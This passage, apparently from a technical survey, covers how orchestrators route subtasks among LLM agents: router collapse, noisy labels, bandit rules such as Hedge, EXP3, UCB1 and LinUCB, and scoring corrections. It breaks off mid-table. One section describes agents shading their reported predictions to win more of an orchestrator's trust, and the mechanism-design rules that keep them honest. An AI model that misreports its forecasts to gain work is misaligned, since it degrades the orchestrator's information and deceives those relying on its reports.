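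Preferring cheaper models on ties contributed little to this saving. Without that preference, EquiRouter's relative cost rose by only 0.2 percentage points on RouterBench and by 1.0 to 1.5 points on the other benchmarks. When the researchers trained the router only to predict performance, without any comparisons, it failed to match the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks. Learning from comparisons therefore seems to matter more than the rule for ties.

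### Routers that always pick the cheapest model

Collapse can also go in the opposite direction. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (May 2026), Garg and Sagtani trained routers to choose among four Gemma 4 models of different sizes. The correct label for each query was the cheapest model whose answer received full marks. In the training and test data from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of queries.

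A router that always picks the smallest model is right 79.3% of the time. The three trained routers scored between 79.27% and 79.40%, and almost never picked another model. A router trained on random numbers instead of real features of the query and one trained on shuffled labels also scored 79.3%.

The researchers then gave more weight to the rarer labels during training. The router identified 47.1% of the queries that belonged to the smallest model, 13.3% and 9.3% of those for the middle two, and 54.8% of those for the largest. Its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%.

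Garg and Sagtani take this as evidence that the router can learn the task, but the evidence is rather weak, because the four rates average about 31% and random guessing would average 25%. The features, such as length and punctuation, seem to be poor predictors of which model a query needs. When a router can't tell queries apart, always giving the most common answer maximises accuracy, so reweighting can't make up for uninformative features.

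Routing this way can cause many more errors on other kinds of work. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the smallest model answered 42.9% correctly and the largest 83.3%. A router that learned from Alpaca to use the smallest model would therefore get about 40 fewer answers right per 100 questions than if it used the largest.

Faulty grading can distort such labels. The main grader was itself one of the four Gemma models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers and 42.4% of the smallest model's. A program that compared the final choices with the answer key marked 82.1% and 53.2% correct. The grader therefore understated the largest model's advantage over the smallest, at 16 points instead of 29. On MedQA, it overstated the advantage by 10 points.

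Strict length limits also cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. The program that checked the answer key excluded replies in which it couldn't find a choice, so its figures are also imperfect.

It isn't clear how much these grading faults contributed to the collapse. The researchers measured the faults on MMLU and MedQA but trained the routers only on Alpaca, which has no answer key. They also report an effect of 13 to 17 points, but describe it once as lost routing performance and once as a difference between grading methods. There is much stronger evidence that the imbalance in the labels caused the collapse, although only for one family of models.

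### Labels that depend on a single answer

Even an accurate grader can produce a misleading label if each model answers only once. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of answering a query correctly, and model B, which is cheaper, has a 40% chance. If the label goes to the cheapest model that succeeds, B gets it 40% of the time. A gets it only when A succeeds and B fails, which happens 36% of the time. B gets the label slightly more often, although A is 20 percentage points more likely to be correct.

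Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how unstable such labels are. They rewrote each query in five ways without changing its meaning and ran six models five times on each version. The apparent best model changed between samples for 97% of queries from the GPQA science test, 64.5% from a mathematics test and 66.5% from a reading test. Some of these changes don't matter, because models of similar ability can easily swap places.

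The researchers then trained seven existing types of router on summaries of the repeated runs instead of single answers. The summaries averaged each model's results and penalised models whose results varied a lot. Results improved in 40 of 42 comparisons, mostly by a few hundredths on a scale that combines quality and cost. In a separate test of one router, averaging alone raised the mean score from 0.612 to 0.626, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.648.

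Nine runs per model worked almost as well as 25. In the example of A and B, A comes out ahead in 74% of nine-run comparisons, compared with 36% of single-run comparisons. An orchestrator that builds its scores from a small test set can improve them by repeating runs, which takes little extra compute and also reduces the optimizer's curse.

### Commercial routers against random choice

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, October 2026) compared six commercial routers in 14 settings with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The random choice used Opus just often enough to match the average cost of the router being tested. The test had 800 queries in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work.

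Every commercial router scored below random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and in 13 of the 14 settings the gap was larger than the margin of error. The exception was a router that the researchers had fitted to their own training data.

Choosing at random between Gemini and Opus did well because Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate and cost 96% less. If Opus would cost $100 for a batch of queries, sending a random half of them to Gemini would reduce the total to about $52 and lose only 0.8 points of accuracy. Many commercial routers used models that were worse value for money, so even a sensible choice among those models could do worse than a random choice between Gemini and Opus.

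Researchers at Fastino Labs, the company behind the audit, also built their own router for this pair. It predicted each query's difficulty and sent the hardest queries to Opus. At three different budgets, its accuracy was 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 points below random choice, with margins of error about as large as the gaps or larger, so its results were hard to distinguish from random choice. On the harder queries, Opus led Gemini by 7.2 points with a margin of error of 7.6, so there was little to gain from routing them to Opus.

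Sending the hardest queries to the strongest model isn't always the best use of money anyway. Wang and colleagues use a standard model of test results, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between a model's ability θ and a query's difficulty d. The gain from using the stronger model is

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If the abilities are 2 and 0, the stronger model succeeds on 73% of queries with difficulty 1 and the weaker one on 27%, a gain of 46 points. At difficulty 5, the rates are about 5% and 1%, so paying for the stronger model gains only 4 points. The audit criticises commercial routers because difficulty has little effect on their choices, but this may partly be a reasonable response to cost. The researchers acknowledge that preferring the stronger model for nearly impossible queries is a judgement about what users want.

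The audit also found little specialisation among its 26 models, so a single ability score predicted their results almost as well as a more detailed profile. This may not hold for other groups of models. In Garg and Sagtani's results, Gemma 4's largest model scored 98.8% on one coding test and Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.2%. Llama led by 23 points on MMLU according to the grader's scores, but Gemma's score was 24 points higher when marked by the answer key than by the grader, so Llama's apparent advantage in knowledge could come largely from the grading.

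These results also show that concentration is a poor measure of a router's quality, since spreading work more evenly doesn't help if many of the models are a poor choice. Orca, the router with the largest deficit, spread each type of query over dozens of models.

The audit covers single benchmark questions, not long jobs with many subtasks, and each model answered each query only once. Routing could help more when the available agents differ as much as A and B. Even so, comparing any router with a random mix of two good models at the same cost is a useful test, and most of the commercial products failed it.

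### How far the comparison with agents holds

When a gate sends more tokens to one expert, that expert trains on them and often improves enough to justify the preference. By then it isn't necessarily overrated, and the main loss is what the other experts could have learned. An agent assigned work in a multi-agent system is mostly fixed, so the comparison with experts works best for agents that somebody keeps tuning.

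Equal load is also the wrong goal for most orchestrators. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) gives two reasons to balance load in a network: to train every expert and to avoid delays on busy devices. Neither reason makes B as good as A, so an even split makes sense mainly if A slows down under heavy load or has a request limit.

Bias-adjusted balancing looks more like exploration because it makes idle experts more likely to be selected. But it keeps raising an expert's bias until the load is equal, however badly that expert performs. An orchestrator should test a neglected agent only until it has enough evidence to judge it.

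The comparison between agents and the experts in a mixture-of-experts network is closest on selective feedback, because the gate gets no feedback on how unselected experts would have performed. This missing information is enough to cause lock-in even without training. When a mixture-of-experts network collapses, the favoured expert also improves through training.

Routers that choose between complete models usually start with results from every model, so their collapse needs a different explanation, such as reliance on averages or unbalanced labels. But once a router is in use, its log contains only the results of the models it chose. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method that learns from such logs and corrects for how the earlier system assigned queries. An orchestrator could apply a similar correction to its own records, but only if each agent has received some subtasks of every type.

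## Assignment rules from bandit and expert-advice theory

An orchestrator needs a rule for turning scores into assignments. The greedy rule always picks the agent with the highest score. In the earlier example of A and B, it leaves B with the work about 30% of the time. Statisticians have looked for better rules since the 1930s, originally for medical trials. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the aim was to learn which drug works while harming as few patients as possible.

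### When the orchestrator sees every agent's result

The easiest case is full feedback, in which the orchestrator learns how every agent would have done on each subtask. It could get this feedback by running every agent or by asking each for a prediction that it can check later. Researchers call this problem prediction with expert advice, and the best-known rule for it is Hedge.

Every agent starts with a weight of 1. After each subtask, Hedge multiplies each agent's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and η sets how fast the weights change. It then picks an agent at random, with probability proportional to weight.

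Suppose η is 0.1. If A fails its first subtask and B succeeds, A's chance of getting the next one falls only from 50% to 47.5%, whereas the greedy rule would drop A entirely. After 100 subtasks, A has typically failed 40 times and B 60 times, so A's chance is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. After 200 subtasks, it is 98%.

Hedge's guarantee doesn't require agents to have fixed success rates. For any sequence of results fixed in advance, with T subtasks, K agents and a well-chosen η, its expected regret is at most

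√(T ln K / 2).

For two agents and 1,000 subtasks, the limit is about 19 successes. Quadrupling the number of subtasks only doubles the limit, so the possible loss per subtask shrinks as the job goes on.

### When it sees only the chosen agent's result

Under selective feedback, the orchestrator can't apply Hedge directly because it doesn't know the other agents' losses. The EXP3 algorithm estimates them. As Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) explain in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, it keeps Hedge's update but replaces each loss with an unbiased estimate:

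estimated loss = loss / (probability of choosing that agent), if the agent was chosen, and 0 otherwise.

If A has a 10% chance of selection and fails, the failure counts as 10. A runs on only about one subtask in ten, so each recorded failure also stands in for about nine others that the orchestrator would have missed. On average, the estimate equals the true loss.

EXP3 avoids lock-in because an agent's weight can fall only when it is given work. If B gets most of the subtasks, its failures keep lowering its weight while A is idle and its weight stays the same, so A's chance of selection rises. The drawback is that the weights are noisy. With η at 0.1, a single failure counted as a loss of 10 cuts A's weight by 63%.

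The guarantee is therefore weaker. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) gives limits that grow with √(T ln K) for Hedge and √(TK ln K) for EXP3. With the usual constants, EXP3's limit is √(2TK ln K), which is 2√K times Hedge's:

| Agents | Most Hedge can lose in 1,000 subtasks | Most EXP3 can lose in 1,000 subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 53 |
| 10 | 34 | 215 |
| 100 | 48 | 960 |

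These are worst-case limits on expected regret, and actual losses are usually much smaller. Still, adding agents increases regret only a little when the orchestrator sees every result, but a lot when it sees only one. With 100 agents, EXP3's limit for 1,000 subtasks is so high that it guarantees almost nothing.

### Giving untested agents the benefit of the doubt

An orchestrator can do better than EXP3 if success rates stay fairly constant. The simplest option is to give a small, random share of the subtasks to randomly chosen agents and the rest to the agent that currently looks best. If that share is 10% and there are only A and B, half of the random subtasks go to B even after the orchestrator has identified A as better. The orchestrator therefore loses about 10 successes per 1,000 subtasks while the share stays at 10%.

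UCB1 targets its exploration instead. It is the standard algorithm from Choi and colleagues' two-peer experiment, and it gives the next subtask to the agent with the highest value of

average success + c × √(ln t / n).

Here t is the number of subtasks so far, n is the number the agent has done, and c sets the size of the bonus. An agent with few results gets a large bonus, so the rule treats it as possibly very good until the evidence shows otherwise.

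Suppose A failed its only test and the greedy rule then gave B everything. After 20 subtasks, B has 8 successes in 19 and A has 0 in 1. With c = 1, the values are:

- B: 8/19 + √(ln 20 / 19) = 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82
- A: 0/1 + √(ln 20 / 1) = 0 + 1.73 = 1.73

UCB1 therefore gives the next subtask to A. If A fails again, its value falls to 1.23, which is still higher than B's. A would have to fail four more subtasks in a row before B got another one, and because A's true success rate is 60%, the chance of that is less than 3%. Even then, A's bonus would grow while it was idle, so A would get another subtask later.

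When success rates are fixed, the regret of rules like UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of subtasks. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) note in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* that this is the best possible rate.

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. The orchestrator keeps a probability distribution over each agent's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high.

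If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, an agent with s successes and f failures has a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. In the example above, that is Beta(9, 12) for B and Beta(1, 2) for A, so A has a 34% chance of drawing the higher number and getting the next subtask. If A gets it, its chance of getting the one after that rises to 60% if it succeeds and falls to 21% if it fails. Thompson sampling therefore retests A less readily than UCB1 does, but A would probably get another subtask within the next few.

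### When an agent changes

A provider can update a model at any time, and a long record then makes the orchestrator slow to adjust. Suppose Hedge has run on A and B for 1,000 subtasks with η at 0.1. B has failed about 200 more times than A, so its weight is roughly 500 million times smaller. If an update then raises B's success rate to 80%, B's weight will need about 1,000 more subtasks to catch up.

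The fixed-share rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, prevents this by keeping every weight from getting that small. Each time Hedge adjusts the weights, the rule takes a small fraction of every agent's weight and divides the total equally among the agents. If the fraction is 0.1%, B gets between 2% and 3% of the work before the update and as much as A about 150 subtasks after it. While B is still the worse agent, the system loses about 5 successes per 1,000 subtasks by giving it this work.

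An orchestrator using UCB1 can instead drop old results or give them less weight. A sliding window counts only the most recent subtasks, such as the last 200, while discounting multiplies the weight of every old result by a factor such as 0.99 after each new subtask. Either way, an idle agent's n shrinks and its bonus grows. An agent with no results in the window counts as untested and immediately gets a subtask. The orchestrator therefore never stops using subtasks as tests, even if no agent ever changes.

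If the provider announces the update, the orchestrator can start again. *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restarting at each of M known changes multiplies the usual limit on regret by √(M + 1), so three updates double it. The paper also notes that a short window follows changes quickly but makes scores noisier.

### When the best agent depends on the subtask

UCB1 keeps one average per agent, so it could settle on an agent that is good on average but poor at some types of subtask. One solution is to run a separate copy of UCB1 for each type. A more efficient one is LinUCB, which Li and colleagues developed to choose news stories for Yahoo's front page.

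LinUCB describes each choice by a list of numbers, x, such as the subtask's length, its programming language and whether it involves a database. It assumes that an agent's expected result is a weighted sum of these numbers, estimates the weights θ from past results, and picks the agent with the highest value of

θ·x + α × √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The matrix A (unrelated to agent A) summarises the kinds of subtask the agent has already done. The bonus is large when the new subtask is unlike those. If x records only the task type, the bonus for an agent with n results on that type is α/√(n + 1). An agent that has done 99 bug fixes and no documentation work then gets a bonus of 0.1α on its next bug fix and α on its first documentation task.

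With more informative features, results on one type of subtask can improve predictions about another. In tests on more than 33 million recorded events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the user and the article, and its advantage was larger when data were scarce. The weighted sum is still an assumption, and the orchestrator's predictions will be wrong if, for example, an agent handles long subtasks and database subtasks well but fails on long database subtasks.

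### Agents that shade their reports

The rules so far assume that agents don't try to influence their own scores. Suppose an orchestrator asks ten agents how likely a code change is to pass its tests, and trusts each agent according to how accurate its past predictions were. It scores each prediction p with the quadratic loss (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent whose only goal is to minimise its expected loss should report the probability it believes.

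But an agent may care about its share of the orchestrator's trust, which also depends on how the others do. Freeman and colleagues show that an agent can then gain by misreporting under an algorithm closely related to Hedge. Suppose one agent thinks the chance of a pass is 50% and the other nine report 0. If the change passes, all nine lose weight, so a good prediction in that case gains the first agent a larger share. With equal starting weights and an η of 0.5, it does best by reporting about 62%. This raises its expected share only from 12.57% to 12.66%, but it gives the orchestrator a worse prediction. By contrast, *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) finds that agents have no reason to misreport under the quadratic loss if they care only about their own weight, not their share.

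Freeman and colleagues restore honesty by changing the update to

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average weights each agent's loss by its current share. An agent's new share now falls in a straight line as its own loss rises. The report with the lowest expected loss therefore also gives the highest expected share, and that report is the honest one.

This rule also limits regret. The best agent's share starts at 1/K and can't exceed 1, so it can grow by at most a factor of K over the whole job. Taking logarithms shows that the orchestrator's regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT, which is 2√(T ln K) with the best η. On data from a forecasting contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, the researchers found almost the same regret as with the usual algorithms.

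Keeping agents honest seemed to increase regret more when feedback was selective. The researchers' rule for that case has an upper bound on regret that grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T, and *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on that rule's regret. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, then reduced the growth to about √T with a small correction to the estimated losses. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000 lost successes in a million subtasks.

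These guarantees cover agents that care only about their chance of selection in the next round, as *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) points out. An agent that plans further ahead might accept a small loss now to get more work later. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends the theory to such agents.

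A bigger problem for orchestrators is that these rules select the best forecaster, who may not be the best worker. If A and B honestly predict their own success at 60% and 40%, both have an average quadratic loss of 0.24, so the rule ranks them equally. An agent that fails 90% of the time and predicts a 10% chance of success would rank above both, with a loss of 0.09. The rules therefore suit choosing a reviewer, who predicts whether someone else's work will pass. When choosing a worker, an orchestrator could use honest predictions as information about the subtask, but it should still score agents on their results.

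### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

A language model could follow any of these rules if the prompt explained it, but it might make mistakes. Choi and colleagues checked this in their test of Qwen with one peer that was 60% accurate and another that was 40% accurate. In that test, lock-in means that the worse peer was assigned most of the last ten questions.

| How the next peer was chosen | Runs locked in on the worse peer | Regret reported |
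|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with a prompt to balance exploring and exploiting | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen, with the UCB1 formula in the prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Qwen, with UCB1 values computed by a program | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB1 directly, without Qwen | 0.0% | 9.8 |

The formula alone removed only about half of the lock-in. Qwen could evidently pick the higher of two numbers when given them, so its difficulty was in calculating them. If these runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the main experiment, the regret column must be something like a count of wrong choices, because always picking the worse peer would lose only 10 successes.

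Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, and a current model would probably calculate the formula correctly, especially if it could run code. But once a program has computed the values, having the model choose adds nothing unless it has information that the values don't include. An orchestrator might as well let the program pick the agent and use the language model to describe the subtask.

MACE (Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration), by Choi and colleagues, uses LinUCB to decide which peer each model should consult before revising its answer. Nine numbers describe each possible consultation. Three measure how much the peer's wording differs from the model's own, three measure how much it differs from everyone else's, and the other three are the peer's past performance, the round number and a constant. The reward is the average of the model's new score and its improvement, which gives 1 for correcting a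 wrong answer, 0.5 for keeping a right one, 0 for keeping a wrong one, and −0.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

MACE learned on half of each benchmark's questions, and the researchers then froze its weights for the other half. This table gives the models' average accuracy on the second half after the last round of consultation:

| Benchmark | Models chose peers themselves | Random peer | MACE |
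|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several passages) | 24.3% | 23.8% | 26.9% |
| Math500 (harder mathematics problems) | 60.3% | 57.6% | 68.3% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 46.0% | 43.9% | 57.6% |

Exploration seems to account for much of the gain. On HotpotQA, MACE without its exploration bonus reached 19.3%, worse than random choice. Regret was lowest when α, which sets the size of the bonus, was between 0.5 and 1. At 0.1, regret was higher than with random choice. Describing the peers' records in words instead of numbers didn't help the models that chose for themselves.

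On GPQA, the weaker models gained most. Qwen finished the learning phase at 57.6% with MACE and 33.3% when choosing for itself, while GPT-5's figures were 66.7% and 65.7%. MACE may mainly have taught the weaker models to consult GPT-5. The researchers didn't compare MACE with a rule that always has them consult GPT-5, which might have done as well on those questions. A fixed rule like that wouldn't work on HotpotQA, where the useful passages kept moving between copies of Qwen.

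MACE also has a theoretical guarantee that its expected regret grows no faster than √T × log T, so its average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, whereas the greedy rule's may not. The proof assumes that the expected reward is exactly a weighted sum of the nine numbers, that the weights never change, and that the features and the noise in the rewards are bounded in size or nearly so. The weights probably did change in the experiments, because the peers kept revising their answers. The proof also requires a bonus several times larger than the one that worked best.

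The bound on MACE's losses is of little use for short jobs. For two agents described by a single constant, with no context, it allows a loss of more than 1,000 successes in 1,000 subtasks, although always choosing B would lose only 200. The bound falls below the loss from always choosing B only after tens of thousands of subtasks. The experiments are better evidence than the bound that MACE is useful.

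### Screening before exploring

Symphony-Coord applies similar ideas to assigning subtasks. It first ranks the available agents by their past success, their recent reliability and how well their descriptions match the subtask, and keeps the top three. LinUCB then picks one of the three based on each agent's match to the subtask, reputation, current load, response time and availability.

Guan and colleagues tested versions of the system on 100 medical questions. A single agent scored 51%. The score rose to 77% when the system split questions into subtasks and always used the top-ranked agent, and to 86% when it used LinUCB to choose among the top three. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 9-point gain from learning is promising but uncertain.

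In a separate simulation, the researchers suddenly made a strong agent unreliable. The calls and failures came from profiles of five real models. A call counted as a success if it finished without an error and in the right format, even if the answer was wrong. The learning router succeeded on 89% of calls before the change and 84% after it, and recovered within 69 steps. The success rate of a copy that had stopped learning fell from 90% to 17% and never recovered.

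However, screening can bring lock-in back. If A's bad start keeps it out of the top three, LinUCB can't select it, whatever its bonus. With 20 agents and a shortlist of three, the best agent for a subtask made the shortlist 81% of the time. A simple precaution would be to reserve one of the three places for an agent with few recent results.

A neglected agent may get only a small bonus even if it makes the shortlist. MACE keeps a separate matrix for each peer, so its estimate for an untested peer stays uncertain. Symphony-Coord uses one matrix for all agents, so its bonus reflects uncertainty about how much reputation or response time matters in general. If A has a poor reputation because of one failure, and the system has already seen many other agents with poor reputations, A's bonus will be small.

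Symphony-Coord runs each subtask several times, takes a vote, and gives a bonus to runs that match the winning answer. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus can reinforce a mistake that most agents share. They limit it and suggest reducing it when an outside check contradicts the vote.

### What exploration costs

The theory counts every failure equally, but real failures differ widely in cost. Testing B on a subtask instead of giving it to A lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If a failure costs $10 to fix, the test costs $2 on average. If a failure deletes a customer's data and costs $10,000, the same test costs $2,000. An orchestrator that follows UCB1 on every subtask would eventually run such expensive tests, because the formula doesn't account for the cost of a failure.

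It could explore only on low-stakes work, such as drafts that a person will check anyway. The results will be useful if this work resembles the important work. If the low-stakes work is easier, the results will make weak agents look better than they are, as easy subtasks did for B in the Simpson's paradox example.

A shadow run avoids that problem. The orchestrator gives the subtask to its preferred agent and runs another agent on a copy, whose output it grades but doesn't use. This takes extra tokens and grading but causes no additional failures for the user. Shadow runs on every subtask would give the orchestrator the full feedback it needs to use Hedge, but a sample of perhaps 5% would be enough to reveal an agent like A. If an automatic test can tell good work from bad, the orchestrator can use whichever output passes. A and B together would then succeed on 76% of subtasks if their failures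 are independent. Work that sends emails or changes a live database needs a safe copy of the environment, and some work can't be copied at all.

Late grades can make UCB1 send too many subtasks to one agent. In the UCB1 example, if the orchestrator hands out 20 subtasks before the next grade arrives, all 20 go to A, because A's value stays the same until then. If n also counts unfinished subtasks, A gets four and B gets the next. Thompson sampling spreads the work without this change, because it makes a new random draw for each subtask. Guan and colleagues found that updating Symphony-Coord once every ten tasks gave nearly the same final accuracy as updating after each one, while longer delays gradually lowered it.

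An orchestrator can't learn from subtasks that nobody grades, whether it explores with a bonus or a random draw. It should therefore explore on subtasks that it expects to be graded.

Testing also takes more subtasks when there are many task types. Testing each of ten agents 20 times on each of 20 task types would take 4,000 subtasks, more than many users will ever assign. LinUCB needs fewer tests because it shares evidence between types. But for a type that comes up only a few times a year, the orchestrator may do best to skip the tests and use the agent that is strongest on similar work.

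An orchestrator can compare these rules without trying each one on live work. Li and colleagues show that a log of randomly assigned choices is enough to evaluate a new rule fairly. The evaluation keeps only the logged cases where the new rule would have made the same choice. If an orchestrator assigned even 5% of its low-stakes subtasks at random and recorded the results, it could later use them to compare UCB1, Thompson sampling and its current method.

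## Scores that correct for luck, difficulty and stale evidence

An exploration rule determines which agents to test, but the orchestrator still has to turn the results into scores. The simplest score is the fraction of subtasks an agent completed successfully. This score is misleading when it reflects luck, easy subtasks, old results or generous grading. Each of these problems has a standard correction, but the correction can introduce another error.

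### Short records

Suppose one agent has completed 3 of 3 subtasks and another has completed 80 of 100. Their raw success rates are 100% and 80%, but three results are weak evidence. Shrinkage moves the shorter record further towards the group average than the longer one. The orchestrator gives every agent some imaginary results to start with, called a prior. If the prior has a successes and b failures, written Beta(a, b), then after s successes in n real subtasks

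score = (s + a) / (n + a + b).

A Beta(7, 3) prior assumes an average success rate of 70%. With this prior, the first agent scores 10/13, or 0.77, and the second scores 87/110, or 0.79, which reverses their raw ranking. A Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, gives 0.80 and 0.79, so it is too weak to reverse the ranking.

The strength of the prior should depend on how much agents' true success rates differ. Beta(7, 3) suits a group whose rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the prior should contain about 83 imaginary results instead of ten, because a high raw score would more often be due to luck. In the earlier trial of ten equally good agents, the winner's score averaged 0.90, although its true rate was 0.70. Beta(7, 3) lowers that score to 0.80. Half of the error remains because this prior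 is meant for agents with different true rates, and these agents all had the same one.

The prior also affects lock-in. Suppose A fails its first subtask, B succeeds at its first, and the orchestrator always picks the agent with the higher score. With a Beta(7, 3) prior, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.73. If B then succeeds at its usual rate of 40%, its score drops below A's after about five more subtasks, and the orchestrator picks A again. With a Beta(3, 7) prior, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.36. B's score then rises towards 0.40, so A gets no work unless B has an unlucky run.

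Shrinkage does harm when an agent is unlike the group. If most agents succeed 40% of the time and the prior is Beta(4, 6), a new agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 15 results to overtake an established agent with a score of 0.70. It may never get those 15 subtasks unless the orchestrator sometimes assigns work to lower-scoring agents.

### Separate scores for each type of subtask

Separate scores would reveal that B is good at one type of subtask and poor at another, but they spread the evidence thinly. With 1,000 results, ten agents and 12 types, each score depends on about eight results. The orchestrator can link the scores by shrinking each one towards the agent's own overall rate:

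score for a type = (s + k × overall rate) / (n + k).

If B's overall success rate is 65% and k is 5, B's score on a new task type starts at 0.65 and drops to 0.48 after 4 successes in 10 attempts. Until B has enough results on the new type, its skill at other types inflates its score.

Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, tested separate scores for different kinds of subtask with language-model agents. The system sorts the subtasks for each skill into 12 groups by difficulty, dependence on other subtasks and need for tools. Each agent keeps a Beta score for every other agent in each group. The prior comes from the other agent's stated confidence, and a group with no results can borrow a little evidence from a neighbouring one. The system subtracts half a standard deviation from each score to allow for uncertainty. An agent delegates only if another agent's reduced score is at least 0.05 higher than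 its own.

One test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Qiao set up one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent for quick local edits and another for work across a whole codebase.

| Scoring method | Self-contained issues solved | Issues with linked parts solved |
|---|---|---|
| One score per skill | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Separate scores | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| Separate scores with uncertainty penalty | 33.5% | 24.8% |

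With one score per skill, the quick editor was assigned complex issues that it couldn't solve because it had done well on simple ones. Scoring simple and complex issues separately mostly fixed this. Qiao reports an overall gain of 9 points, from 22.3% to 31.4%, but the rates in the table and the size of each group imply a gain of about 7 points.

A second test used GAIA, the set of research-style questions in DecisionBench, with three GPT-4o agents. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 44.2%, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Given the number of questions Qiao lists for each difficulty level, accuracy on level 2 would have to exceed 100%. The figures would fit if the paper had swapped the counts for levels 2 and 3 by mistake.

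Separate scores also need accurate sorting. On SWE-bench Lite, the system solved 31.4% of issues when the sorting was 85% accurate and 21.8% when it was 50% accurate, which was slightly worse than using one score per skill. Using too many groups also hurts performance. On GAIA, accuracy fell from 44.2% with three groups to 39.5% with 12.

The uncertainty penalty is the reverse of UCB1's bonus, and it can keep work going to a weak agent instead of an untested one. Suppose agent B has succeeded at 40 of 100 subtasks and agent A is untested, with a Beta(1, 1) prior for both. A's expected success rate is 0.50 and B's is 0.40. After the penalty, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.38, so B keeps the work.

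Qiao argues that the system's regret grows only logarithmically, but the argument relies on a result for rules that add a bonus. A rule that subtracts a penalty can leave A idle forever. In the simulation that tested the penalty, the untested specialists succeeded 35% of the time and the generalist 40%, so avoiding the specialists was bound to look like the better choice. A penalty makes sense when failure does serious harm, provided that the orchestrator tries untested agents on tasks where failure matters less.

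### Difficulty within a type

Some subtasks are harder than others of the same type. The model σ(θ − d) from the audit of commercial routers can correct for this because it separates an agent's ability, θ, from a subtask's difficulty, d. Psychologists call this approach item response theory.

In the earlier Simpson's paradox example, B had the better overall record only because most of its subtasks were easy. Suppose A's ability is 0.5, B's is −0.5, and the difficulties are −2.3 for easy subtasks and 0 for hard ones. The model then predicts that A succeeds on 94% of easy subtasks and 62% of hard ones, and B on 86% and 38%. These predictions are all within about 2 points of the actual rates, so one ability number per agent is enough to rank A first.

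An Elo rule, adapted from chess ratings, updates these numbers after every result:

new ability = old ability + K × (result − predicted chance).

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rule adds an amount to A's ability and subtracts the same amount from the subtask's difficulty. With K at 0.1, an easy success raises A's ability by 0.006 and a hard one raises it by 0.038, so an agent gains little by collecting easy successes.

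The model needs overlap between the agents' work. If A did only hard subtasks and B only easy ones, the orchestrator couldn't tell from their results whether A was weak or its subtasks were hard. Most subtasks in a real job are also new, so the orchestrator has to predict their difficulty from features such as length. It should do this before assigning them, because a grader who labels a subtask "hard" after seeing a failure will excuse the failure. A single ability score also hides specialisation, so the orchestrator still needs separate scores for very different types of subtask.

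### Uneven assignment

The orchestrator can also correct for an uneven mix of work without estimating difficulty, if it recorded the probability p that each agent would get each subtask. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each of an agent's results by that probability, as EXP3 does with losses. For N subtasks in all,

estimated success rate = (1/N) × Σ (result / p),

where the sum covers the subtasks the agent did. Suppose the orchestrator gave A each easy subtask with probability 0.2 and each hard one with probability 0.8. A's 19 easy successes then count as 95, and its 48 hard successes count as 60. Across all 200 subtasks, its estimated rate is 155/200, or 77.5%. The same calculation gives B 62.5%. These match the rates the two agents would achieve on an equal mix.

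Like EXP3's estimates, this one is noisy when p is small. Capping the weights makes it steadier but brings back some of the bias.

A doubly robust estimate reduces the noise by starting with a predicted success rate m for every subtask and using the results to correct it:

estimated success rate = (1/N) × [Σ m + Σ (result − m) / p].

The first sum covers all subtasks and the second covers those the agent did. If the predictions for A were 90% on easy subtasks and 50% on hard ones, the first part would give 70% and the corrections would add 7.5 points. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, but it can be badly wrong if both are wrong.

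Both methods fail if the orchestrator always picks the agent with the top score, because every other agent then has zero probability of being chosen. They also fail if a language model picks the agent and nobody knows how likely that choice was. A program that assigns even a small share of subtasks at random can record the probabilities exactly.

### Old results

Decay works much like the discounting in UCB1. The orchestrator multiplies an agent's past successes and failures by a factor λ before adding each new result. A smaller λ forgets faster but makes the score noisier:

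| λ | New results needed to halve an old error | Standard error for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
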